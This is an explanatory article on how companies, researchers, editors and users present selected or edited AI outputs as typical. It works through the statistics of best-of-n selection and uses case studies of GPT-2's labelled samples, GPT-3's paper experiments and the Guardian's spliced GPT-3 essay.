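# Selective presentation of sample outputs in AI launches, demos and papers

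## How choosing and editing samples changes what they show

When a company or research group announces an AI system, most people first see it through a few examples its makers picked, such as a page of generated text, a row of pictures or a short video, and they judge the system by them. Selective presentation means showing outputs that are better than the rest, or that somebody arranged or altered, so that the audience takes them for the system's ordinary behaviour.

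Generative models are programs that produce text, images, audio or video in response to an input, called a prompt. A sample is one output for one prompt. A curated sample is one that a person chose from several because it was better or more striking. An uncurated sample is shown without choosing among outputs, though somebody may still have chosen the prompt. Cherry-picking means showing favourable outputs as if they were typical, so a page of results openly labelled as the best is curated but not cherry-picked.

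### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token by sampling, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

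The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the split becomes 94 to 6 at T = 0.5 and 67 to 33 at T = 2. At T = 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different draw near the start can change the rest of the text. Many image generators also rely on chance. They start from random noise and refine it into a picture, so different noise gives a different picture.

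In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. At temperature 0, which should in theory give a single answer, the number of distinct texts was still 24% of the number of runs for one model and 9% for the other. Any change of wording, including harmless paraphrase, counted as a distinct text.

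The variation that remains at temperature 0 comes from how servers process requests. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the chips add up numbers, which changes the rounding errors. With a fixed order, all 1,000 texts came out the same. Ordinary users seldom have that option, and some cannot lower the temperature at all. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 requires a temperature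 of 1.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, some better than others, and whoever prepares a showcase chooses which one the public sees.

### Five ways a showcase can mislead

The makers of a showcase can choose among outputs or prompts, edit the result or speed it up, misdescribe what went into the model, or show an answer that nobody checked. In rarer and more serious cases, they present text or footage as a model's work when the model didn't produce it.

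Choosing among outputs is the easiest of these to quantify. Let p be the share of a model's outputs to some prompt that a reader would call good. One good output proves only that p is greater than zero. It could come from a model that succeeds nine times in ten, or from one that succeeds once in a hundred and was run many times. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know how many outputs somebody generated to get the one on display.

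If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then it fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one good output in n tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 4 tries | 10 tries | 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| p = 0.1 | 10% | 34% | 65% | 93% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

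If a model fails nine times in ten, someone who runs it 25 times has a 93% chance of getting at least one good sample. With ten tries each, a model that works half the time and one that works a tenth of the time can easily produce equally good showcases.

Best-of-n selection means generating n outputs and keeping the best. Reranking uses a second model to score the outputs and pick the best, so it can run over thousands of outputs without anyone reading them. The best of 25 outputs sits, on average, at about the 96th percentile of what the model produces, so a reader who takes it as typical is judging the model by its top few per cent of outputs.

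Selection can reverse the ranking of two systems. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three programming problems. One system solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90% per try, an average of 53%. The other has probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25%, an average of 13%. If each system gets 20 tries per problem and any successful try counts, the first has an expected score of 67% and the second 84%. This is because the first has only a 2% chance of solving its hardest problem in 20 tries, while the second has a 64% chance of solving its hardest. An audience that sees only the successes would therefore rank the second system higher, even though the first is better for anyone who gets one try.

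### Choosing the prompt

Prompt selection means trying several prompts and showing only those that worked well. Someone who writes m prompts and runs each k times gets m × k tries. If every try has the same probability p of giving a good output, the probability of at least one good output is 1 − (1 − p)^(mk). With five prompts, five runs each and p = 0.1, that probability is 93%, but a caption could truthfully report only five tries because the prompt shown was run five times. The label "first try" can mislead in the same way. If someone runs 20 different prompts once each at p = 0.1, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds on its first try.

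A guarantee that outputs were not selected does not cover the choice of prompts. Google's researchers produced some examples for their 2022 language model PaLM by always taking the most probable token, which gives only one output per prompt. A commenter in the forum thread *Are PaLM outputs cherry-picked?* pointed out that the questions could still have been heavily selected, and that the paper's wording left this unclear.

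Prompts also differ in difficulty, and small changes in wording can change p. The blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) reports a simple trial of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. The blogger kept the title and author of an invented story fixed and varied only the line above them, from "Here is an award winning short story:" to an introduction naming a fan-fiction website. The first wording drew more polished prose, and the last drew more spelling and grammar mistakes. The blogger promised not to cherry-pick and printed five results per prompt, but disclosed leaving out 4 of the 24 tries because they produced something other than a story, such as a copyright notice. Without that disclosure, a reader would have put the rate of usable stories at 100% instead of 83%.

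Choosing which prompt to show can make a model look more reliable than it is, even if every output is shown. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 45 tasks from financial audits, running each task eight times. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts on 44% of tasks. If every task had carried the same 69% chance, it would have passed all eight on only about 5% of tasks. Instead, the model was dependable on many tasks and failed often or always on others. A presenter who picked a dependable task could therefore run it live eight times in a row without a failure, and the audience would still learn little about how the model would do on the next task.

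### Editing, inputs and unchecked answers

When outputs or prompts are only selected, the model still produced the sample shown from the prompt shown, but editing can make that untrue. Cutting the pauses from a recording, joining the good parts of several runs or trimming a text before it goes wrong creates a sample that the model never produced in that form. How much this matters depends on what the viewer is supposed to conclude. The GPT-3 blogger also cut some long sentences short and deleted line breaks, which hardly affects the quality of the prose. Removing a 30-second wait from a video of a voice assistant matters a great deal, because the video is partly meant to show how fast the assistant is.

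Misdescribed inputs make a task look harder than it was. A viewer may believe that a model answered a short spoken question about a live scene when in fact an operator typed a long prompt with hints and attached a few still pictures. Even if the output is genuine and unedited, the viewer credits the model with an ability that nobody has demonstrated. The best-known dispute of this kind was over Google's 2023 hands-on video for its Gemini model. A staged demo is a demonstration whose inputs, timing or outputs differ from what the viewer is led to believe.

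A presenter may show a wrong answer without any selective choice or staging, simply by mistaking fluent text for correct text and not checking it. Such mistakes are easy to miss when skimming because most of the output is usually right. In the audit tests, Claude Opus 5.5 met 96% of the individual grading criteria on average, yet nearly a third of its finished documents failed to meet at least one. Publication makes the mistake worse because readers reasonably assume that a company has checked the few answers in its own announcement.

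Material that the model never produced gives no evidence about the model. Examples include a designer's mock-up and a passage copied from elsewhere but displayed as though the model had just written it. Since there were no tries in these cases, calculations based on the number of tries don't apply.

### What unselected samples can show

Where nobody has selected, even a handful of outputs carries real information, and the formula can be run backwards. Suppose someone fixes the number n in advance, generates n outputs, shows all of them, and all are good. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is p^n. Values of p that make the chance smaller than 5% are hard to believe. Setting p^n = 0.05 and solving gives a 95% lower bound on the success rate:

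p = 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 4 the bound is 47%. An excellent model would usually produce four good outputs out of four, but a model that fails half the time would also do so about once in 16 attempts. With one good unselected output the bound is 5%, with ten it is 74%, and with 25 it is 89%. Establishing a rate of 95% takes 59 good outputs in a row, and establishing 99% takes 299. The bound holds only for prompts like the ones in the test.

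The inference fails when the samples are selected. A model with a 10% success rate that produces 40 outputs will yield at least four good ones 58% of the time. If someone shows only four good ones, they look the same as four successes in four unselected attempts, and a reader who applied the formula would put the success rate above 47%.

Readers usually cannot tell afterwards whether results were selected to look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about a widely used collection of test data, demonstrates this by making an empty idea look good, reporting only 20 data sets that favoured it. The paper adds that an outsider has essentially no way to know whether a choice like this was fair. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) similarly finds that selection in explanations of automated decisions can be impossible to tell from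 ordinary variation, even under strong assumptions about transparency. Neither paper is about showcases of generated text or images, but the same difficulty applies to them because the model might have produced any chosen sample on a first try.

### Existence claims and reliability claims

Whether any of this is deceptive depends on the claim the samples are meant to support. Choosing among outputs does not weaken an existence claim (that a system produced a result at least once). A correct proof is still correct after a thousand failed attempts, although any account of the resources used should include those attempts. But selection leaves almost no support for a reliability claim (that the system usually produces results of a given quality).

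Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving programme, described the difference between a demo and a product in programmers' terms: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()" (Wang, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*). In many programming languages, "any" is true if at least one item in a list passes a test, while "all" requires every item to pass.

In current systems, there is a large gap between how many tasks a model completes at least once and how many it completes every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had an AI agent built on GPT-5 attempt a set of tasks on a computer, ten times each. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times. *Bank-World* (2026) ran three models eight times on each of 25 banking tasks and found that the models rank differently on these two measures.

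| Model | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini | 19 | 0 |
| Opus | 17 | 6 |

Opus ranks last on the first count but first on the second. A reel of successes could have shown Gemini completing 19 different tasks, even though it could not reliably repeat any of them. With only 25 tasks, the exact gaps would shift in another test, but the pattern fits a wider survey. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

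There is still a fair case for showing good examples. They convey what a system can do at its best, which average outputs may hide, and for a new kind of system this is often what people most want to know. Failures are weak evidence of what a system can't do because, as the GPT-3 blogger observed, a failed attempt proves only that the prompt did not work. Users can select too. Someone who wants a slogan or an illustration can generate ten and keep one, and if judging the results is quick, the best of ten is close to the real product for that person. For some questions about danger, a single success is what matters. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) measures attempts to break a model's safety rules in the same way as attempts to solve problems, by whether at least one of k tries succeeds.

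In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy called himself "very unimpressed by demos" and said a little later that "demos are encouraging". He described a faultless ride in a prototype self-driving car around 2014. The ride convinced him that the technology was very close, but years of further work followed. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only "the first nine", and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before.

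A developer can show its best output without implying that it is typical by printing the number of tries beside it, as OpenAI did for its GPT-2 model in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019).

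## GPT-2: samples labelled with the number of tries

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. A person supplied an opening and GPT-2 continued it, in some cases for a page or more. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, so it released only a much smaller version. The announcement included a table of test scores and eight sample texts, which were the part a lay reader could judge.

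Each sample in OpenAI's GPT-2 post carried a label giving the number of tries. The current page no longer shows the samples or their labels, only the word "Loading...", but a copy that the Internet Archive saved in February 2023 still has all eight labelled samples. They read well at first glance, though a careful reader can find a flaw in every one.

| Subject of the prompt | Label | A flaw in the text shown |
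|---|---|---|
| English-speaking unicorns in the Andes | 10 tries | The unicorns have four horns |
| A stolen train carriage of nuclear material | first try | The US Energy Secretary is an invented "Tom Hicks" |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | second try | A sentence about her hoodie appears twice |
| A description of GPT-2 itself | first try | It introduces a figure that isn't there |
| Legolas and Gimli attacking orcs | first try | Gimli is in the thick of a battle he "hadn't taken part in" |
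| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 tries | It credits Thomas Jefferson with words of John Adams |
| A speech by a resurrected, robotic John F. Kennedy | 25 tries | The speech gives way to an email about Kennedy's brain |
| A rant against recycling | 25 tries | One sentence lists "packaging materials" four times |

### What the labels count

If each label covers every output for its prompt, OpenAI generated 70 texts and printed eight. The labels don't make clear how it picked them. "10 tries" could mean that nine attempts failed and the tenth was the first good one, which would suggest a success rate of around one in ten. It could also mean that somebody generated ten texts and kept the favourite, in which case the other nine might have been nearly as good or might have been hopeless. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the research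 paper behind the announcement, captions the unicorn story "Cherry pick of 10 samples", so that text was the best of ten. OpenAI printed none of the other nine in the post or the paper.

A best-of-n label also helps readers infer what the unseen outputs were like. Whoever chose the Kennedy speech presumably thought the other 24 outputs were no better, yet it drifts from a speech into an email exchange about tissue samples. This suggests that GPT-2 seldom managed a complete speech from that prompt. A reader who didn't know the number of tries might take the lapse for one unlucky output.

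Below the samples, OpenAI wrote that it "takes a few tries to get a good sample". It said the model produced "reasonable samples" about 50% of the time on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, but could "perform poorly" on highly technical or obscure material. OpenAI had also seen the model repeat itself, change topic suddenly, and make mistakes about how the world works, such as describing fires burning under water.

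The labels partly fit this account. The Tolkien prompt took one try and the Miley Cyrus prompt took two, as one would expect at a rate of 50%. Recycling is not an obscure subject, but its prompt took 25 tries. Perhaps the angry opening in capital letters was hard to sustain, or perhaps whoever chose the sample wanted one that was better than reasonable. The 50% figure is imprecise, since OpenAI did not define "reasonable" or give the number of texts behind the estimate.

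OpenAI also admitted in a footnote that it had "hand-chosen these samples" and was "thus engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed the results were "not too unrepresentative of the sampling process". "Meta" refers to the selection of prompts. OpenAI gave the number of tries for each prompt it displayed, but not the number of any prompts it had tried and left out. This omission matters most for the three texts labelled "first try", which look like the strongest evidence on the page. At OpenAI's own success rate of 50% for familiar prompts, running six of them once each would produce about three good first tries on average.

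### The unselected samples in the paper

In the paper's appendix, Radford and colleagues also avoided choosing the prompts themselves. They gave the model random passages from web pages they had held back from training and printed its output under the caption "non-cherry-picked completions". Five tables show completions from the smallest of their four models, which had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beside those from the largest, which had 1.5 billion. The passages were about summer outfits with sneakers, Muslim Spain, the ghosts in Pac-Man, soldiers in an American artillery company and file permissions on a Windows computer.

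Both models wrote fluent nonsense. Comparing the columns shows that the larger model, GPT-2, was mostly better at staying on the subject and was no more reliable on facts. Continuing the passage on Spain, the small model placed the Spanish Empire in the 9th century BC and mentioned a "King Alfred II of Sweden". GPT-2 stayed with the Christian reconquest of Spain and ended it in the correct year, 1492, but invented a "Ferdinand IX" and a Battle of Poitiers in 1189. In the passage on the artillery company, the small model ended the article partway through and began a news report about Moscow and Syria. GPT-2 kept to short biographies of soldiers, including a captain who was born in 1829 "during the Revolution" and joined the army in 1836.

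A sixth table has six continuations of one passage from a blog about a mint chocolate cake. Some are plausible recipes. Another advises against using raw sugar "until it's cooled down" and then turns to a card with kittens on it. The showcase lacked this kind of display, which gives several unselected outputs for the same prompt.

These tables don't fairly measure how much selection improved the showcase, because the task was different. Each random passage in the five comparisons was 768 tokens long, which gave the model several hundred words from which to pick up the subject and style, while most of the showcase prompts were only a sentence or two. The unicorn prompt was also unlike ordinary web text. Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2 could handle such prompts but that the quality was "generally lower". The nine missing unicorn stories may well have been worse than one would expect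 from the unselected tables.

GPT-2 might also have copied its good samples from its training data. Radford and colleagues tested for copying by measuring what share of the eight-word sequences in GPT-2's outputs also appeared in the training pages. The share was under 1% for most outputs, compared with a median of 2.6% for real web articles from the held-back set. Famous texts were an exception, and GPT-2 could reproduce the Gettysburg Address, which occurred about 40 times in the training data, when given its first sentence and a half. The test covered outputs generated from random passages, not the eight showcase texts, but it makes wholesale copying an unlikely explanation for those texts.

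The paper also has a table of 30 trivia questions with GPT-2's answers, 22 of which (73%) are right. According to the caption, these are the 30 answers to which the model gave the highest probability, so readers can tell that they aren't representative. The main text reports that GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the whole set of questions correctly. A reader who saw only the table and took it as representative would overestimate the model's accuracy nearly eighteenfold.

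### Whether the labels reached the public

Many news articles concentrated on the unicorn story, according to *Ovid's Unicorns*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters. The commentary gives the story's length as 800 words, but GPT-2's text is about 340 words long.

The count did reach some readers. The day after the announcement, Cockburn's *Independent* article *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019) quoted the first three paragraphs and added that the software "reportedly took 10 attempts" to produce them. It also quoted OpenAI's passage about needing a few tries and succeeding about half the time.

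Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* printed the same three paragraphs without mentioning the ten tries. It reported the 50% figure but applied it to "more conversational writing", when OpenAI had meant subjects that were common in the training data. Futurism's *Amazing New AI Churns Out "Coherent Paragraphs of Text"* also left out the ten tries and reported that GPT-2 "works only about half the time". The World Economic Forum (2019) republished that article. Readers of these pieces had only the 50% figure and would naturally have applied it to the unicorn sample, although talking unicorns were the paper's example of an unfamiliar topic.

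The Seattle Review of Books' *AI is too good at writing* (2019), which credited Gizmodo for the news, reprinted all nine paragraphs of the story and called the examples "kind of stunning". It did not mention the ten tries or the 50%.

Omitting the number of tries can also make a model look worse than it should. Sophos News' *Fake text generator is so good its creators don’t want to release* (2019) described the nuclear train story and pointed out that Rick Perry, not Tom Hicks, was the Energy Secretary, but did not mention that the story was a first try. Its readers could not have known that the story was better evidence of GPT-2's usual output than the more famous unicorn sample.

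In this handful of articles, journalists quoted the samples but omitted the labels, which OpenAI had printed directly above each one. The articles show how easily the labels were dropped, but they are too few to establish how often the press as a whole dropped them.

### Checking the samples without the model

In February 2019, outsiders had few ways to test the showcase because OpenAI had released only the 117-million-parameter model, and the paper's tables show how much it differed from the full GPT-2. A few journalists got access. The *Guardian* entered the opening line of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Gizmodo reported, and GPT-2 continued with a drive to a new job in Seattle and then a teaching post in rural China. *Wired* entered the words "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and got a political conspiracy theory, according to Futurism. These outputs are useful evidence because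 OpenAI had not picked the prompts, but neither report gives the number of tries.

OpenAI put raw output from the withheld model online, and early notes accompanying its code pointed readers to a file of samples that GPT-2 had written without a prompt. On the discussion site Tildes, in a thread about OpenAI's post, one commenter linked to the file, described it as 500 random samples, and found some of them "not nearly as good" as those in the post but still "extremely impressive". Another commenter was less impressed by the unicorn story, in which the explorers see the herd from the air while standing close enough to touch the horns, and complained that readers could not see the worse outputs OpenAI had thrown away.

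The file only partly addressed that complaint, because OpenAI had produced it with different settings from the unicorn story. For the story, OpenAI had used top-k sampling with k = 40, which means that the software draws each token from only the 40 most probable ones. This prevents the occasional very unlikely word that can send a text off course. The raw samples had no such limit, so part of their lower quality may come from the setting rather than the lack of human selection.

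In May 2019 OpenAI released a far larger collection, of about two million samples, that separated the two effects. For each of the four model sizes, including the full one it was still withholding, it published about 250,000 samples with the top-40 limit and another 250,000 without it. OpenAI intended them mainly for research on detecting machine-written text, but outsiders could also use them to estimate the model's typical quality. Judging 100 randomly chosen texts as good or bad would give the success rate to within about 10 percentage points, and judging 1,000 would narrow that to about three. But outsiders still couldn't check the showcase itself, because only OpenAI and the partners with whom it was sharing the model could run the unicorn prompt ten times and read all the results.

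The gap between best and typical output was also relevant to OpenAI's reason for withholding the model. The showcased samples were a reasonable guide to the danger from a propagandist with time to pick the best of ten articles, but a worse guide to the danger of someone flooding a website with thousands of fake reviews, if a person had to read and discard half of them or more. OpenAI's May update listed "the role of humans in the text generation process" among the factors the company had weighed in deciding to release a medium-sized version. When OpenAI later published the full model, it wrote that misuse would become more likely if outputs became "more reliable and coherent".

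That release came in early November 2019, nearly nine months after the announcement, according to Sophos News' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019). OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cited a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the credibility of the full model's texts at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for a model about a quarter of its size. An average rating is better evidence of ordinary quality than eight chosen texts, provided that nobody hand-picked the texts for the survey, but OpenAI did not state in its summary whether anyone had. By then, outsiders could also download GPT-2 and count for themselves how many tries a good sample took.

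## GPT-3: what the paper selected and what its users selected

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could attempt a new task after reading a few examples in the prompt. Most people first encountered it that summer through striking outputs that early users had picked out and posted online. OpenAI's research paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), mostly did not rely on picked samples. The researchers chose the prompts, but they printed several sets of outputs without choosing among them, and in their main test of writing quality a program selected the outputs that readers saw.

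### Poems and made-up words

An appendix to the paper has four GPT-3 poems labeled "uncurated". The prompt contained a poem by C. P. Cavafy and one by John Ashbery, followed by the title "Shadows on the Way" and the name Wallace Stevens, which led GPT-3 to write a poem in Stevens's style. Brown and colleagues wrote that they "first experimented with a few prompts" and then generated four outputs "with no additional editing or selection". To keep only the poem, they cut off each output where GPT-3 started a new title and author or switched to prose commentary.

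The researchers generated the four poems after settling on the prompt, so their earlier experiments don't distort what the poems show about that prompt. If a reader finds all four good, the lower bound explained earlier is a success rate of 47%. If the reader rejects one, the bound drops to about 25%, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still write at least three good poems in about one of every 20 sets of four.

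Neither figure covers other prompts. Brown and colleagues did not report how many "a few" was or what the abandoned prompts produced. They also picked modern verse, a genre in which readers readily accept odd images. The speaker of one poem wants "grey thoughts and blue thoughts" for company on a walk, which would look like a malfunction in a business letter.

In another test, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definitions of invented words and had it use each word in a sentence. They wrote the first sentence as an example, and GPT-3 wrote the other five. It used "Burringo", defined as a car with very fast acceleration, in a sentence about a father who drives one to work. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it made up the past tense "screeghed" and described people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes" before going outside for ice cream. Brown and colleagues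 considered all five sentences correct or at least plausible, though they found the "screeghed" sentence slightly awkward.

They produced these examples in one sitting and "did not omit or repeatedly try any prompts". This is a stronger assurance than the one for the poems because it covers the prompts as well as the outputs. Five good outputs out of five give a lower bound of 55% on the success rate, but the formula fits loosely here because each sentence became part of the prompt for the next, so the five tries were not independent.

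Brown and colleagues gave the same assurance for a test of correcting English grammar. The text describes one human correction followed by five from GPT-3, but the figure prints eleven pairs of sentences, which makes it harder to tell what the assurance covers. The figure does include a mistake, which the caption points out. GPT-3 left the word "cheap" out of its correction of a sentence about renting a house cheap.

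The paper also promised 500 uncurated samples generated without a prompt, to give readers "a better sense of GPT-3's limitations and strengths", and OpenAI released a file of unfiltered samples. Brown and colleagues warned that GPT-3's texts sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves and began to lose coherence over long passages.

### Could readers tell the articles from real news?

A few poems and sentences can't show how well a model usually writes, so Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3's writing on readers. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had GPT-3 and seven smaller models write an article for each. GPT-3 often treated the opening of a news story as a tweet and wrote replies to it, so the researchers put three earlier news articles at the start of the prompt.

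Each model generated five versions of every article. A program then kept the version whose word count was closest to that of the real article, so that length would not sway readers. This was a best-of-5 selection based only on length, not quality. Brown and colleagues wrote that they selected outputs by program "to prevent human cherry-picking".

For each model, about 80 people in the United States took a quiz of 25 articles, about half written by people and the rest by the model. The quiz had two versions, so for each headline, half of the participants saw the real article and the other half saw the generated one. Participants rated each article on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", and guessing would score about 50% on average.

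A low score could also mean that participants weren't paying attention. To check for this, another group took a quiz with deliberately bad articles, which came from a small model that was given no example articles and had extra randomness in its word choice.

| Model that wrote the articles | Parameters | Readers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 160 million | 86% | 83–90% |
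| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3 (full model) | 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

Readers spotted the bad articles 86% of the time, so they were paying attention, but they did no better than guessing on articles from the full GPT-3. They also spent more time on articles from the larger models, so their lower scores on those articles weren't due to less effort.

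The articles in this experiment were only about 200 words long, and longer texts give a model more chances to make mistakes. In a follow-up, Brown and colleagues randomly selected 12 Reuters world news stories, which averaged 569 words. GPT-3's corresponding articles averaged 498 words, and its prompt contained one example article instead of three. To encourage close reading, the researchers added comprehension questions and revealed each article in three stages. With two new groups of about 80 people, accuracy was 88% for the control model's articles and again 52% for GPT-3's.

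Brown and colleagues printed two of GPT-3's short articles in full, the one readers found hardest to identify as machine-written and the one they found easiest. Readers were 12% accurate on the hardest, about a split in the United Methodist Church, so about seven in eight of those who gave an opinion took it for human work. The easiest was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix wearing the same tuxedo to every awards ceremony, and has the television presenter Megyn Kelly telling him "You can change your mind" three times in a row. Only 61% of answers about it were correct. About 35 people saw each generated article, so the 61% has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, and another article might actually have been easier to spot.

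Choosing both extremes by a stated measure gives readers a sense of the range. If the paper had printed only the Methodist article, readers would have seen the most convincing of 25 GPT-3 texts with nothing to compare it to.

### What the experiment left to choice

This experiment supports a claim about GPT-3's reliability, because the readers judged outputs that no person had picked for quality. The claim covers only short news articles, which have a familiar tone and structure. Brown and colleagues ran no comparable test on letters, stories or technical explanations. The claim also depends on a carefully prepared prompt, since a user who typed in only a headline might have got a string of tweets instead of an article.

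The other choices probably mattered less. Brown and colleagues described their 25 headlines as "arbitrarily selected", which guards less against bias than random selection, though they drew the Reuters articles at random. The length rule could also have favoured GPT-3 slightly, because an article that broke off early or rambled on was less likely to match the real one in length.

The quiz measured only whether articles seemed human-written, not whether they were accurate. GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the headline and subtitle, so it had to make up the details. The Methodist article credits several statements to *The Washington Post*, and a participant who checked them might have quickly recognized the article as GPT-3's, but Brown and colleagues told participants not to look anything up.

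### What early users posted

In the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave selected outsiders access to GPT-3 through an online service. Other people used a version of it in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Both groups posted many poems, parodies, imaginary conversations and small pieces of working web-page code on social media. The GPT-2 showcase had listed the number of tries above each sample, but most people who shared a good GPT-3 result had no reason to count their tries.

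*Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes how GPT-3's outputs were selected without anyone intending to mislead. The interface worked like autocomplete, so a user could undo a dull passage, try again, and trim whatever came after the good part. People then shared only their interesting transcripts, and other readers voted for the best of those and passed them on.

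Resharing can make even an accurate report of the number of tries misleading. If 1,000 people each make five tries and post their favourite, and the public reshares only the best post, that post is the best of 5,000 outputs, though its author can truthfully report five tries.

Some users in the discussion tried to present outputs less selectively. One had begun to note how many times they had regenerated a passage, describe the range of outputs wherever they claimed something impressive, and include some runs in which GPT-3 failed. They complained that AI Dungeon did not save discarded versions, so even a link to a complete transcript showed only the impressive ones. They also doubted that numbers could undo the effect of a vivid example, because learning that only 30% of the answers were correct does not feel the same as reading the 70% that were wrong.

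The blogger Arram Sabeti published both unselected and selected outputs in the post *GPT-3*. For the story trial described earlier, Sabeti printed the first five results for each of four prompts, "unlike most of my other GPT-3 posts". Further down the page is a sarcastic essay on whether humans are intelligent. Sabeti wrote of it, "I picked the best responses", but didn't give the number of tries. The essay is many paragraphs long and reads well, but readers can't tell from it how often GPT-3 wrote that well.

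The 20 story openings are more informative. They show, for instance, that the results vary a good deal within each group. One of the five "award winning" stories is about a crowd watching a ship "like pilgrims at an altar", while another is a plain scene of three monsters climbing out of a hole in front of a van.

Sabeti did not report which prompts had produced the four outputs that the post omits. If all four came from one prompt, that prompt produced a story in only five of nine attempts. Sabeti also knew which prompt had produced each story when judging its quality, and expected the "award winning" line to do best. By contrast, the participants in OpenAI's news experiment didn't know who or what had written an article.

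### The *Guardian* essay

The most widely read GPT-3 sample of 2020 was probably "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?", an opinion piece that the *Guardian* published on 8 September. Tobitt (2020) reported three days later in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* that readers had shared it more than 46,000 times.

Tobitt interviewed the two people behind the piece for Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of *Guardian* US, commissioned it, and Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, ran the model. The prompt specified a 500-word opinion piece in simple language on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI" and included an introduction. Porr generated eight articles because the quality of GPT-3's output varied, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found "most thought-provoking".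 According to an explainer by RMIT University, the editors also cut and reordered the text.

GPT-3 did not write the entire article. A person wrote the line "I am here to convince you not to worry" and a promise that AI would not destroy humans. Both were in the introduction in the prompt, and both appear in the published piece. In a later profile for *California Magazine*, Smith quoted them as the words of the "robotic author".

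Taking the best parts of eight outputs is also a much stronger form of selection than taking the best output. Suppose an essay has five parts, each with a 50% chance of being good. A single output has only a 3% chance of being good throughout, and there is a 22% chance that at least one of eight will be. An editor who can take each part from any of the eight has a 98% chance of assembling a good essay, as long as the parts fit together. A reader of the result might credit GPT-3 with sustaining an argument from beginning to end, but a spliced essay can't show whether GPT-3 can do that.

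The *Guardian* disclosed the process in a note at the end of the piece. It said each of the eight essays was "unique, interesting, and advanced a different argument". It could have run one essay in full, but chose to "pick the best parts of each" to show GPT-3's different styles. It also said the piece "took less time to edit than many human op-eds".

The Next Web (2020), a technology news site, objected on the day of publication that the *Guardian* had not published the full original outputs or a record of its edits. The site said that readers therefore couldn't tell whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved most of the credit, and that it was "hard not to suspect" that the editors had thrown out a lot of incomprehensible text. It also suggested that the editing may have gone quickly because the prompt included such a detailed introduction. A writer in a journal from ITP, an art and technology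 programme at New York University, rejected the comparison with ordinary editing because a human columnist does not hand in eight versions for the editor to cut and paste together. The writer also asked why the *Guardian* hadn't run the versions as a series if every one was good enough to publish.

Charlie Beckett, a media professor at the London School of Economics, was kinder, telling Tobitt that the piece was reasonable journalism and a good example of people supervising a text generator. But he found it odd that the *Guardian* had waited until the end to mention the human prompts and editing, and he would have liked to see the raw material.

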